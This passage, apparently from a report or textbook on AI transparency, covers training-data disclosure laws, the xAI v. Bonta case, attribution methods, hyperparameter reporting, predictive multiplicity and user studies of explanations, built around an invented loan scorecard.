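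Developers have to disclose hardly any detail about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the deal. But only the two parties to a licence know what the data contain, so an auditor looking for bias learns very little about what went into a model trained entirely on licensed material. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this limited disclosure and the broad size bands as weaker than what the group had proposed.

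On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, order corrections, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether any particular work was in the data.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs and covers all the company's systems together. It touches on nearly all of the twelve topics, but most of the answers are too general to use. It lists the sources as public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but doesn't name any individual source or owner. The data "may be protected by copyright", and some "may include personal information". OpenAI processes the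 data with "a variety of techniques". The most definite answers are that collection began in about 2018 and continues, and that the datasets contain trillions of tokens.

OpenAI disclosed more under the European template. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and is dated one day before the model's European release.

| What the template asks for | What OpenAI answered |
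|---|---|
| Size of the text data | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top band |
| Large public datasets, with links | Text from Common Crawl, without a link or version |
| Domain names in the top 10 per cent | Types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, but no domain names |
| Whether it licensed data from rights holders: yes or no | "Other", a box OpenAI added, with a note about broad partnerships |
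| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| User data | None from interactions with the model, but some from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |

Common Crawl is a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Without knowing which version was used, a website's owner can't look up whether their pages were included. Omitting the domain names is more serious. The Commission's notice refers to a summary "in narrative form", which gives OpenAI an argument for describing types of site, but the template itself calls for a list and suggests a downloadable file.

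The 2013 date for crawling is also puzzling, because OpenAI was founded in 2015 and told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to older material that somebody else had gathered, but neither document explains the difference. In the answers on user data, a hurried reader might see the "no" about interactions with the model and miss that ChatGPT conversations may have been used.

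Anthropic's California disclosure is longer and has similar problems. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* compares it with the statute. Anthropic gave the size of its data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion by 2024. For the collection dates, Anthropic referred readers to its model documentation, but Johnston couldn't find the dates in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure mentions web data and commercial suppliers, but not the company's own project to buy and scan books. Johnston still considers it perhaps the best of the major developers' disclosures. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the statute heading by heading, which makes omissions easier to find, but it describes its sources only as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

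Some developers document their training data much better than others. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored the first five European summaries they could find against 242 criteria. They gave 1 point for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for an insufficient answer, weighted the results by importance, and calculated separate scores for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 per cent. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

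In January 2026 the researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early August, when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, and none of the developers had disclosed which websites it crawled. The count on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page has since reached 80, with another 46 models apparently lacking a required summary. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The prospect of fines seems to have persuaded developers to publish summaries, but it has done much less to improve their content.

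The grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, counting optional fields as compulsory. A low grade is not a finding that the developer broke the law. The grades also favour developers with little to fill in. Bria AI, which got an A for usefulness, trained its image model only on licensed data, and the template calls for very little information about such data.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. It makes three constitutional claims: that the law takes its property without compensation, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague.

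The property claim concerns trade secrets. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the secrets xAI claims include the sources, sizes and types of its datasets, and how they serve its models' purpose. In its complaint, which National Law Review quotes, the company calls the law a "roadmap" for competitors. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

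California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company can keep a selection secret even if it owns none of the items, just as a chef's list of suppliers can be a trade secret even if the chef doesn't own the farms.

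Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that full European summaries would give away nothing of value, since all the large developers train on more or less everything publicly available. If so, their lists of domains would be nearly identical. This is plausible for web text, but outsiders can't confirm it until developers publish the lists. It is less plausible for data that developers buy or commission. The exact proportions in which they mix their sources, which neither law requires them to disclose, may also be worth more to a rival than the sources' names.

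The speech claim depends on how strictly courts review the law. The research institute LawAI explains that American courts treat a duty to publish product information as a regulation of speech. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to it. The company argues that the state's only stated interest was consumers' curiosity, and that consumers care more about how well a product works than about its datasets. It also alleges that the law discriminates by viewpoint.

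California argues that the summaries are factual information about a product, which courts review less strictly, and that they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting California, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that this law doesn't unduly burden xAI's speech.

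In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. On the early evidence, he considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and a final ruling on the constitutional claims will take longer.

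Forrest's question matters because both sides' arguments depend on how much detail the law requires. If five vague paragraphs like OpenAI's comply with AB 2013, xAI would lose very few secrets, but consumers would gain very little. If the law requires developers to name their sources, it becomes more useful, but the trade-secret claim becomes more serious. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for xAI on strict scrutiny could put almost any disclosure law at risk, including those unrelated to AI.

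### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why those contents were included or how anyone could contest them. People build datasets through improvised decisions but document them as if they had followed a plan, which hides the points where they could have decided differently. For example, developers don't disclose how their web crawlers choose which pages to collect, and those choices can favour older, well-connected English-language institutions.

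The loan datasheet supports Orr's argument. An applicant who knows that self-employed people make up 1.5 per cent of the data can complain about the figure. Learning that the lender deleted 1,500 loans because they lacked payslips lets the applicant dispute that rule, perhaps by pointing out that tax returns would have served just as well.

But nobody would have asked about the payslip rule without first seeing the 1.5 per cent figure. On minimum standards, Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues that basic information about sources is not enough for full accountability but is necessary for other forms of oversight. Several AI researchers and policy groups similarly argued in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic facts about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency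 Law* (2026).

Orr is right about what the two laws leave out, but that is a reason to add to them. AB 2013 already requires developers to state the purpose of any cleaning, so they could give their reasons there. Datasheets include questions about motivation and collection, but a datasheet written two years later may contain the tidy story that Orr describes. The lender can reduce this risk by recording each decision at the time, with the date, the alternatives it considered and the number of loans affected.

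### Reasons for holding back

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish loan records. Removing names isn't enough, since an income, a debt and a loan date together may match only one person in a small town. For the scorecard, the lender should do little more than publish a datasheet and give auditors confidential access to the records.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for refusing to tell people about their own data. Researchers at two California universities sent access requests to prominent AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that none of the replies addressed their question about training data. Answering that question properly isn't simple because a search for a common name finds many people and the developer has to verify who is asking. An index open to everyone would also let strangers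 search for anybody's phone number.

Copyright gives developers a financial reason to be vague about their training data, because naming a source can amount to admitting that they used it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) compares two American rulings from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected the fair use defence. Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data, so a developer with a similar collection could lose a lot of money by publishing a precise list.

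This explains the silence but does not justify it, since the European summary is partly meant to help rights holders enforce their rights. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents and found no general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that they had used their works. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 412, would let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to provide a list of the materials it used. That December, an OpenAI representative urged lawmakers not to require such disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

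For now, rights holders mostly have to sue to find out whether their work was used for training, and even then the answer may be unreliable. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta identified just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and that the judge called the idea that there were no others "rather fanciful".

Scale is the least convincing of these reasons. At three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. But rights holders don't need to read them, because a computer can search an index of that size in seconds. Scale is therefore a good argument against a printed list of works, but not against a search service.

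### From the data to one output

Even if the lender's supplier published everything, the applicant would not know why the model gave its answer about the letter, because training merges the effects of all the examples into the same parameters. Even in the scorecard, no single past loan accounts for the 50 points.

Influence functions are one way of trying to trace an output back to examples. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method estimates how an output would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again, without actually doing so:

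change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of examples and z is the one removed. The term ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on that example changes with each parameter, and so how strongly the example pulled on the parameters. H measures how sharply the error over all the examples rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, and ∇f describes how the output changes as the parameters change.

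The formula works for a simple model that predicts the same risk for every self-employed borrower, equal to the share who fell behind (42 of 600, or 7 per cent). With half the squared error as L, H is 1 and ∇L(z) is the prediction minus the outcome. Removing a borrower who fell behind, whose outcome counts as 1, should change the prediction by (0.07 − 1) / 600, or −0.155 percentage points. Recalculating without that borrower gives 41 / 599, or 6.845 per cent, which matches the predicted drop to three decimal places. Removing a borrower who repaid would raise the prediction by only about 0.012 points. An auditor can use such figures to find the records that affect the prediction most and check those for errors first.

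The formula assumes that training settled at a stable best point, which large neural networks generally don't reach. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates for deep networks are often inaccurate. Bae and colleagues later showed that, for such networks, the estimates correspond poorly to retraining without the example. They better approximate the effect of adjusting the finished model while keeping its parameters and predictions close to what they were. The estimates are still informative, but an author can't learn from them what the model would have been like without their book.

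In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential training passages were more often related to the output by theme in larger models, while in small models they tended to share its exact words. Influence was usually spread over many passages, which makes it hard to attribute an answer to a single source. The study examined models before fine-tuning, whereas a lender would normally use a fine-tuned one.

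OLMoTrace takes a more literal approach. The Allen Institute for AI released it in 2025 for its OLMo models, whose training data it publishes. When a user selects a response, the software:

1. finds stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data
2. keeps the longer and more unusual ones
3. retrieves documents that contain them
4. ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole response.

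OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens of training data within seconds for text that matches a model's output word for word. The matches are found directly in the data rather than estimated, so a user can see that a surprising claim also appears on a particular web page, or that a poem isn't as original as it looked. But a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, and OLMoTrace's developers warn against reading it that way. If thousands of pages contain a phrase, deleting the ten displayed probably wouldn't change the output. The software also misses paraphrases and translations, so a writer whose argument the model has reworded would find no match.

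Neither tool would help the refused applicant much. OLMoTrace might match a common phrase in the answer "the letter shows no savings" to thousands of unrelated training documents, even though the facts came from the letter itself. Influence functions need the model's parameters and its training data, and few suppliers give customers either.

The lender has a better option for the scorecard, because retraining it on 40,000 loans takes seconds. The lender could recover the incomes of the 1,500 deleted self-employed borrowers from their tax returns, restore those loans to the training data, and retrain. It could then score last year's self-employed applicants with both versions. If the old version approves 400 of 1,000 and the new one approves 460, the payslip rule affected at least 60 decisions. The lender has to use the same training settings both times, or it can't tell whether the data or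 the settings caused the difference.

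## Reporting hyperparameters and the training procedure

The lender needs a record of the scorecard's hyperparameters and the rest of its training procedure so that it can repeat the settings exactly when it retrains the scorecard. The table shows such a record for the invented scorecard, next to the settings of Olmo 3 Base 32B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the model's training.

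| Item | Invented scorecard | Olmo 3 Base 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Weighted sum of three factors; 4 parameters | Transformer with 64 layers; 32 billion parameters |
| Learning rate | 0.1 throughout | Rises to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates, then falls to about 0.00006 |
| Batch size | 400 loans | 8.4 million tokens |
| Passes over the data | 20 | 0.93 (5.5 trillion of 5.93 trillion tokens) |
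| Regularisation | Penalty on large weights, strength 0.01 | Weight decay, except on the numbers that represent tokens |
| Random seed | 17 | Two runs of the second stage with different seeds, then an average of their weights |
| Later training | None | 100 billion selected tokens in each of those two runs, then 100 billion more with many long documents |
| Computing power | Two seconds on a laptop | About 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips |

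Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training examples, for example by penalising large weights. Weight decay does this by shrinking the weights slightly at every update. The random seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same seed produces the same choices.

A reported value can be correct and still mislead. Olmo 3 was trained for 0.93 passes over a prepared mixture. For each topic, the developers had discarded the worst 40 per cent of web text and repeated the best up to seven times. A reader who saw only the 0.93 figure could wrongly conclude that the model saw each document at most once.

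The base model went through three further stages of training to learn to reason before it answers: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory for these stages is less developed, so they found good settings by trial. For the first stage, they ran four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours. A full record should include the rejected settings, because the best result of four attempts is less impressive than the same result from a single attempt.

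### What the record is good for

Reproducing a model is the most demanding use of its reported training details. With the loan data, the code and the settings, an auditor can retrain the scorecard in seconds and check that the weights are 4, −50 and −2. For a large language model, rounding differences between computers make an identical copy unlikely, and few people could afford to try.

Researchers can still reproduce part of a training run. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on the Swiss language model of the same name, describes replaying the exact data from the first 20,000 updates of Olmo 3's predecessor. The researchers matched its main settings but used their own training method. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached the same error as the original with 46 per cent fewer tokens, and their 7-billion-parameter model with 30 per cent fewer. Because the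 data were the same, better data can't explain the difference. But the comparison covers only the start of training, so it doesn't show that the finished models would differ as much.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) now releases models specifically for such experiments. On 30 November 2026, it published Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with a shared training recipe. Researchers can take a copy saved partway through training, change a setting and continue training from there.

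Auditors can also use the record to find mistakes. Hernández-Cano and colleagues expected their 70-billion-parameter model to improve markedly when they lowered the learning rate near the end of training, but it didn't. Their main hypothesis is that the peak rate of 0.00001 was too low, and they say they lacked time to test more values at full scale. They also tried a less precise number format that made training about 26 per cent faster, but went back to the old one when the error jumped. A buyer could not learn about the possible learning-rate problem or the abandoned number format from the finished weights.

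The record is also useful for estimating costs. Ettinger and colleagues put the whole process for Olmo 3 Think 32B, the reasoning model, at about 56 days. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, that comes to

56 × 24 × 1,024 × 2 ≈ $2.75 million

The $2.75 million figure does not include most of the research, because the team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A competitor would need more than that to build a similar model from scratch.

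By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. For Olmo 3 Base 32B, that is 6 × 32 billion × 5.8 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. For the largest Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it is about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both are below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. Outsiders can't make this estimate for most commercial models, because training compute is among the topics companies are most opaque about, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

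None of this helps the refused applicant understand the score. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 400 loans, training could produce a formula in which missed payments raise the score or lower it, depending on the data.

### When a setting decides the case

There is one important exception. Suppose the lender had used stronger regularisation. Training then minimises the error on past loans plus a penalty, λ × w², for each weight w, where λ is the strength that the lender chooses. If the error grows with the square of the distance from −50, and the other weights stay where they are, the missed-payment weight is the value that minimises

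(w + 50)² + λw²

The minimum is at w = −50 / (1 + λ). The lender's setting of 0.01 gives −49.5, which it rounds to −50. A setting of 0.67 gives −30, and the applicant's score becomes

300 + 160 − 30 − 70 = 360

The lender would have approved the loan automatically, and the applicant might never have heard about the stranger's phone bill.

The two formulas can be equally accurate. Suppose the lender tries both on 10,000 other past loans, and they differ only on 200 borrowers, whom the second approves and the first refuses. If 100 of them repaid and 100 fell behind, each formula is wrong about 100 of the 200, so accuracy alone gives the lender no reason to prefer −50 to −30.

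### How many people it affects

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) say that a prediction problem has predictive multiplicity when several models perform almost equally well on it but give conflicting predictions. They illustrate this with 100 cases and four formulas. Here the cases are borrowers in four groups of 25.

| Group | What the borrowers did | Formula A | Formula B | Formula C | Formula D |
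|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fell behind | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 2 | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 3 | Repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | Fell behind | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each formula gives the right answer for 75 borrowers, and no weighted sum of the two factors behind these groups can do better. But any two of the formulas disagree on 50 borrowers, and no borrower gets the same answer from all of them.

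Marx and colleagues define a measure for each of these facts. Let h₀ be the model in use, h any rival whose error rate is at most ε higher, and n the number of people. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival gives a different answer:

α = (1/n) Σ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracket counts 1 if the two models disagree about person i and 0 if they agree. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the lender switched to a single rival:

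δ = max over h of (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

In the example, ambiguity is 100 per cent and discrepancy is 50 per cent. The models' error rates limit discrepancy. When the only answers are yes and no, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the disagreements can't outnumber the two models' errors added together. This gives δ ≤ 2R + ε, where R is the error rate of the model in use, so the limit is lower when that model is more accurate.

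Marx and colleagues also measured both quantities on real records of criminal defendants, using weighted sums to predict who would reoffend. One model that was 1 per cent less accurate than the best model gave a different prediction from it for over 17 per cent of people. Across all models this close in accuracy, the choice of model changed the prediction for 44 per cent of people.

These are worst cases, because the method searches for the rival model that disagrees most, even if no developer would reach it by adjusting a few settings. It also counts conflicts on the training data. A lender that changes only its regularisation would probably see fewer decisions change. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) lists the choice of dataset and the randomness of training as causes alongside hyperparameters. The random seed would matter little for the scorecard, because this kind of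 formula has a single best solution for given data and settings. But it can change a neural network's individual decisions.

A count of yes-or-no conflicts can also miss conflicting risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that two models can give the same yes-or-no answer in every case and still assign conflicting risks. If one model puts a borrower's risk at 4 per cent and another at 9, both may approve the loan, but a lender that sets interest by risk would charge a different rate depending on which model it used.

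More recent research tries to settle the disagreement. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests a procedure that compares two models' predictions with actual outcomes for the people on whom the models disagree. If one model gives such a group an average risk of 8 per cent, the other gives it 20, and 9 per cent fell behind on repayments, the second model is wrong about the group and the developer can correct it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also looks for the cause in the training data, for example in outlying records that no good model can predict correctly. Both approaches need enough similar people with known outcomes, and the 600 self-employed borrowers in the lender's data may be too few.

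### Whether anyone is wronged

The refused applicant could ask why they should lose a loan over a setting that somebody chose for no particular reason. Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who named the wider phenomenon "model multiplicity" in 2022, see this as a serious problem for justifying decisions. If an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, accuracy doesn't explain why the lender used the one that refused it. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose result depends on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

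*Cross-model Fairness* (2022) likewise treats the ad hoc choice of one of several equally good models as a possible harm to individuals. But it also points out that each person could ask for the model that favours them, and granting that request may make other people worse off. If the lender can fund only a fixed number of loans, switching to −30 moves some applicants up and pushes out others, who could then make the same complaint about the new formula.

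In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions are a concern when they are made at scale, though they aren't necessarily wrong in themselves. If ten lenders use different models, an applicant whom one lender rejects for an arbitrary reason can try another, but if all ten buy the same model, the same arbitrary setting leads every lender to reject the applicant.

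This is a good reason to worry more about a supplier that serves most of a market than about one small lender. The small lender should still check, because it may not know that its choice of regularisation affected any decisions. By contrast, it chose the threshold of 360 openly and can defend it, even though any threshold leaves somebody just below it. Once it knows about the effect of regularisation, it may find a reason for its choice. If an unpaid loan costs more than a repaid one earns, for example, the lender has a financial reason to prefer the stricter of the two equally accurate formulas.

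Black, Raghavan and Barocas also see an opportunity for developers to choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) warns that this may help less than expected, partly because structural biases can lead all the good models to rate some qualified people as risky. The payslip rule could have this effect, because every version of the scorecard that the lender trains on the filtered loans learns from the same few self-employed borrowers, whatever the settings.

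Averaging the models doesn't settle the matter either. The average of −50 and −30 is −40, which gives the applicant 350 and another refusal. Somebody also still has to decide which models to include.

The lender can instead find out which decisions would change if the formula were trained differently. It could train many versions with different reasonable settings and slightly different samples of past loans, keep 100 with about the same accuracy, and score each applicant with all of them. If 98 of the 100 versions refuse an applicant, the choice of settings hardly affects the decision. If 45 approve, the lender should tell the loan officer, who can then decide without treating 340 as a firm result. It should also tell the applicant that "45 of 100 equally accurate versions of our formula would have approved your loan", which the applicant can use in an appeal.

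### Open weights and open recipes

A bank that wants to run this test on a language model needs to know how the developer trained it. Many developers let anyone download their models, but this alone doesn't reveal the training procedure. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights, where people can download and run the trained parameters, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight models, and Olmo is open source. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data.

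Someone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and layers but can't work out the learning rate, the number of passes over the training data or the random seed, because many different training runs could have led to similar weights.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the model's parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The code must include the settings used in training, which include hyperparameters. One of the main criticisms of the definition is that it doesn't require developers to release the data itself.

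| | Open weights | OSI's AI definition | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes, with copies saved during training |
| Training code and settings | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed description of the data | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| The data themselves | Optional | No, but the developer must say where to obtain public data | Yes |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the OSI definition requires. This must mean the OSI's AI definition, because the ten criteria printed beside the count come from its older software definition, which doesn't mention training data. The sixteen also can't include every open model, because complete recipes exist for some. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its weights, data and training code, and the European Open Source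 AI Index (2026), which rates data, weights, training code and documentation separately, lists both Apertus and Olmo 3.

A licence can add to the confusion because it states what people may do with the files they receive, not which files the developer has to release. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an OSI-approved licence, but notes that this doesn't mean they meet the OSI's AI definition. A buyer should therefore ask specifically for the training code and settings, and check that they match the version on offer. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website now presents version 1.5, and the settings from 2025 may no longer apply to it.

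### What the EU requires for authorities only

The AI Act requires developers to write down much of this information without publishing it. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. It has to cover:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the training process and methods, with the key design choices and the reasons for them
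- what the model is designed to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters
- the data, including their source and how the developer selected them
- the computing power and time that training took
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

Companies that build the model into their own products get a shorter document that lists the architecture and size but not the computing power. The public gets only the summary of training content. Authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so a developer can't easily refuse them by citing trade secrets.

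Annex XI doesn't mention the learning rate, the batch size or the seed. A developer might describe its "training methods" in a few paragraphs that would satisfy an official but wouldn't help an engineer repeat the run. The Act also exempts developers from this documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model poses systemic risk. The training settings of an exempt model may exist only in the developer's own files.

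The lender's scorecard falls under the postponed rules for high-risk systems in Article 11 and Annex IV. The lender will have to document the system's general logic, main design choices, what it optimises, computing resources and test results, and keep that documentation for ten years. Annex IV does not expressly require the lender to report how many applicants would get a different answer from an equally accurate model. Marx and colleagues want developers to report that number as routinely as they report test error, and the lender can include it in the same documentation.

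## Testing whether people understand what is disclosed

The notice to the refused applicant contains everything they need to discover the stranger's missed payment, but the lender doesn't know whether people who read it would do so. To find out, the lender has to set tasks that only people who understood the notice are likely to get right, because asking readers whether it was clear won't show whether they understood it.

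### What to measure

| Ability | Task in the loan case | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for another case | Someone with the same income and debts has two missed payments. What happens? | Refusal |
| Predict the effect of a change | This applicant reduces the debts to €12,000. What happens? | The score stays below 360, and an officer decides |
| Notice an error | The applicant's papers show that the phone bill isn't theirs | The reader names the missed payment |
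| Correct an input | What should the applicant send, and to whom? | The papers, to the lender and the credit bureau |
| Contest the decision | What can the applicant do about the refusal? | Ask a second officer to reconsider |
| Rely on advice only when it is right | An officer gets a model's recommendations on several files, some of them wrong | The officer follows the right ones and rejects the others |

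Researchers call the prediction tasks simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In forward simulation, people predict an output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, people see the original input, output and explanation, and predict the model's output for a changed input.

Tests of whether people can spot errors or know when to rely on advice also need to include cases where the data and advice are correct. Otherwise, an applicant who disputes every entry and an officer who ignores all advice would both get perfect scores without understanding what was disclosed.

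How informed people feel can be a poor guide to how they perform, and none of these tasks measures it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found in an experiment that participants' sense of understanding and trust partly explained why they relied on the AI too much. Participants with a better objective understanding of the factors made better decisions.

### When visible workings hid a mistake

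*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, like the loan scorecard. The researchers randomly varied whether people could see the weights and whether the model used two factors or eight, but kept its predictions practically the same, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

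In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-factor model were best at predicting its output. They were also slightly more confident in their model than people who had the eight-factor model with hidden weights were in theirs. But they did not follow its ordinary predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

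The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants also got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. For those participants, seeing the weights made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people were probably so occupied with the weights that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

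A loan officer who sees the scoring formula might similarly check the arithmetic but overlook that the bureau matched the missed payment to the applicant on only two details. The lender could ask officers to assess each file before they see the score, and put a warning about weak matches above the formula. These remedies worked for members of the public estimating apartment prices, so the lender should check that they also work for its officers.

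Expertise doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists examining a model that predicted who had a high income. Each used either SHAP or a readable additive model with a chart for each factor. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age.

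The data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important factors appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no less likely to consider it ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it as ready. Respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, which is another argument for readable models. An organisation that relies on auditors to catch faults should also test the auditors by planting some faults for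 them to find.

### Following advice, right or wrong

Ideally, an officer using a model makes better decisions than either would alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and AI achieve this. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the AI.

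On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. They generally made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

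More recent evidence is only slightly more favourable. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' scores typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points. Compared with no AI help, advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

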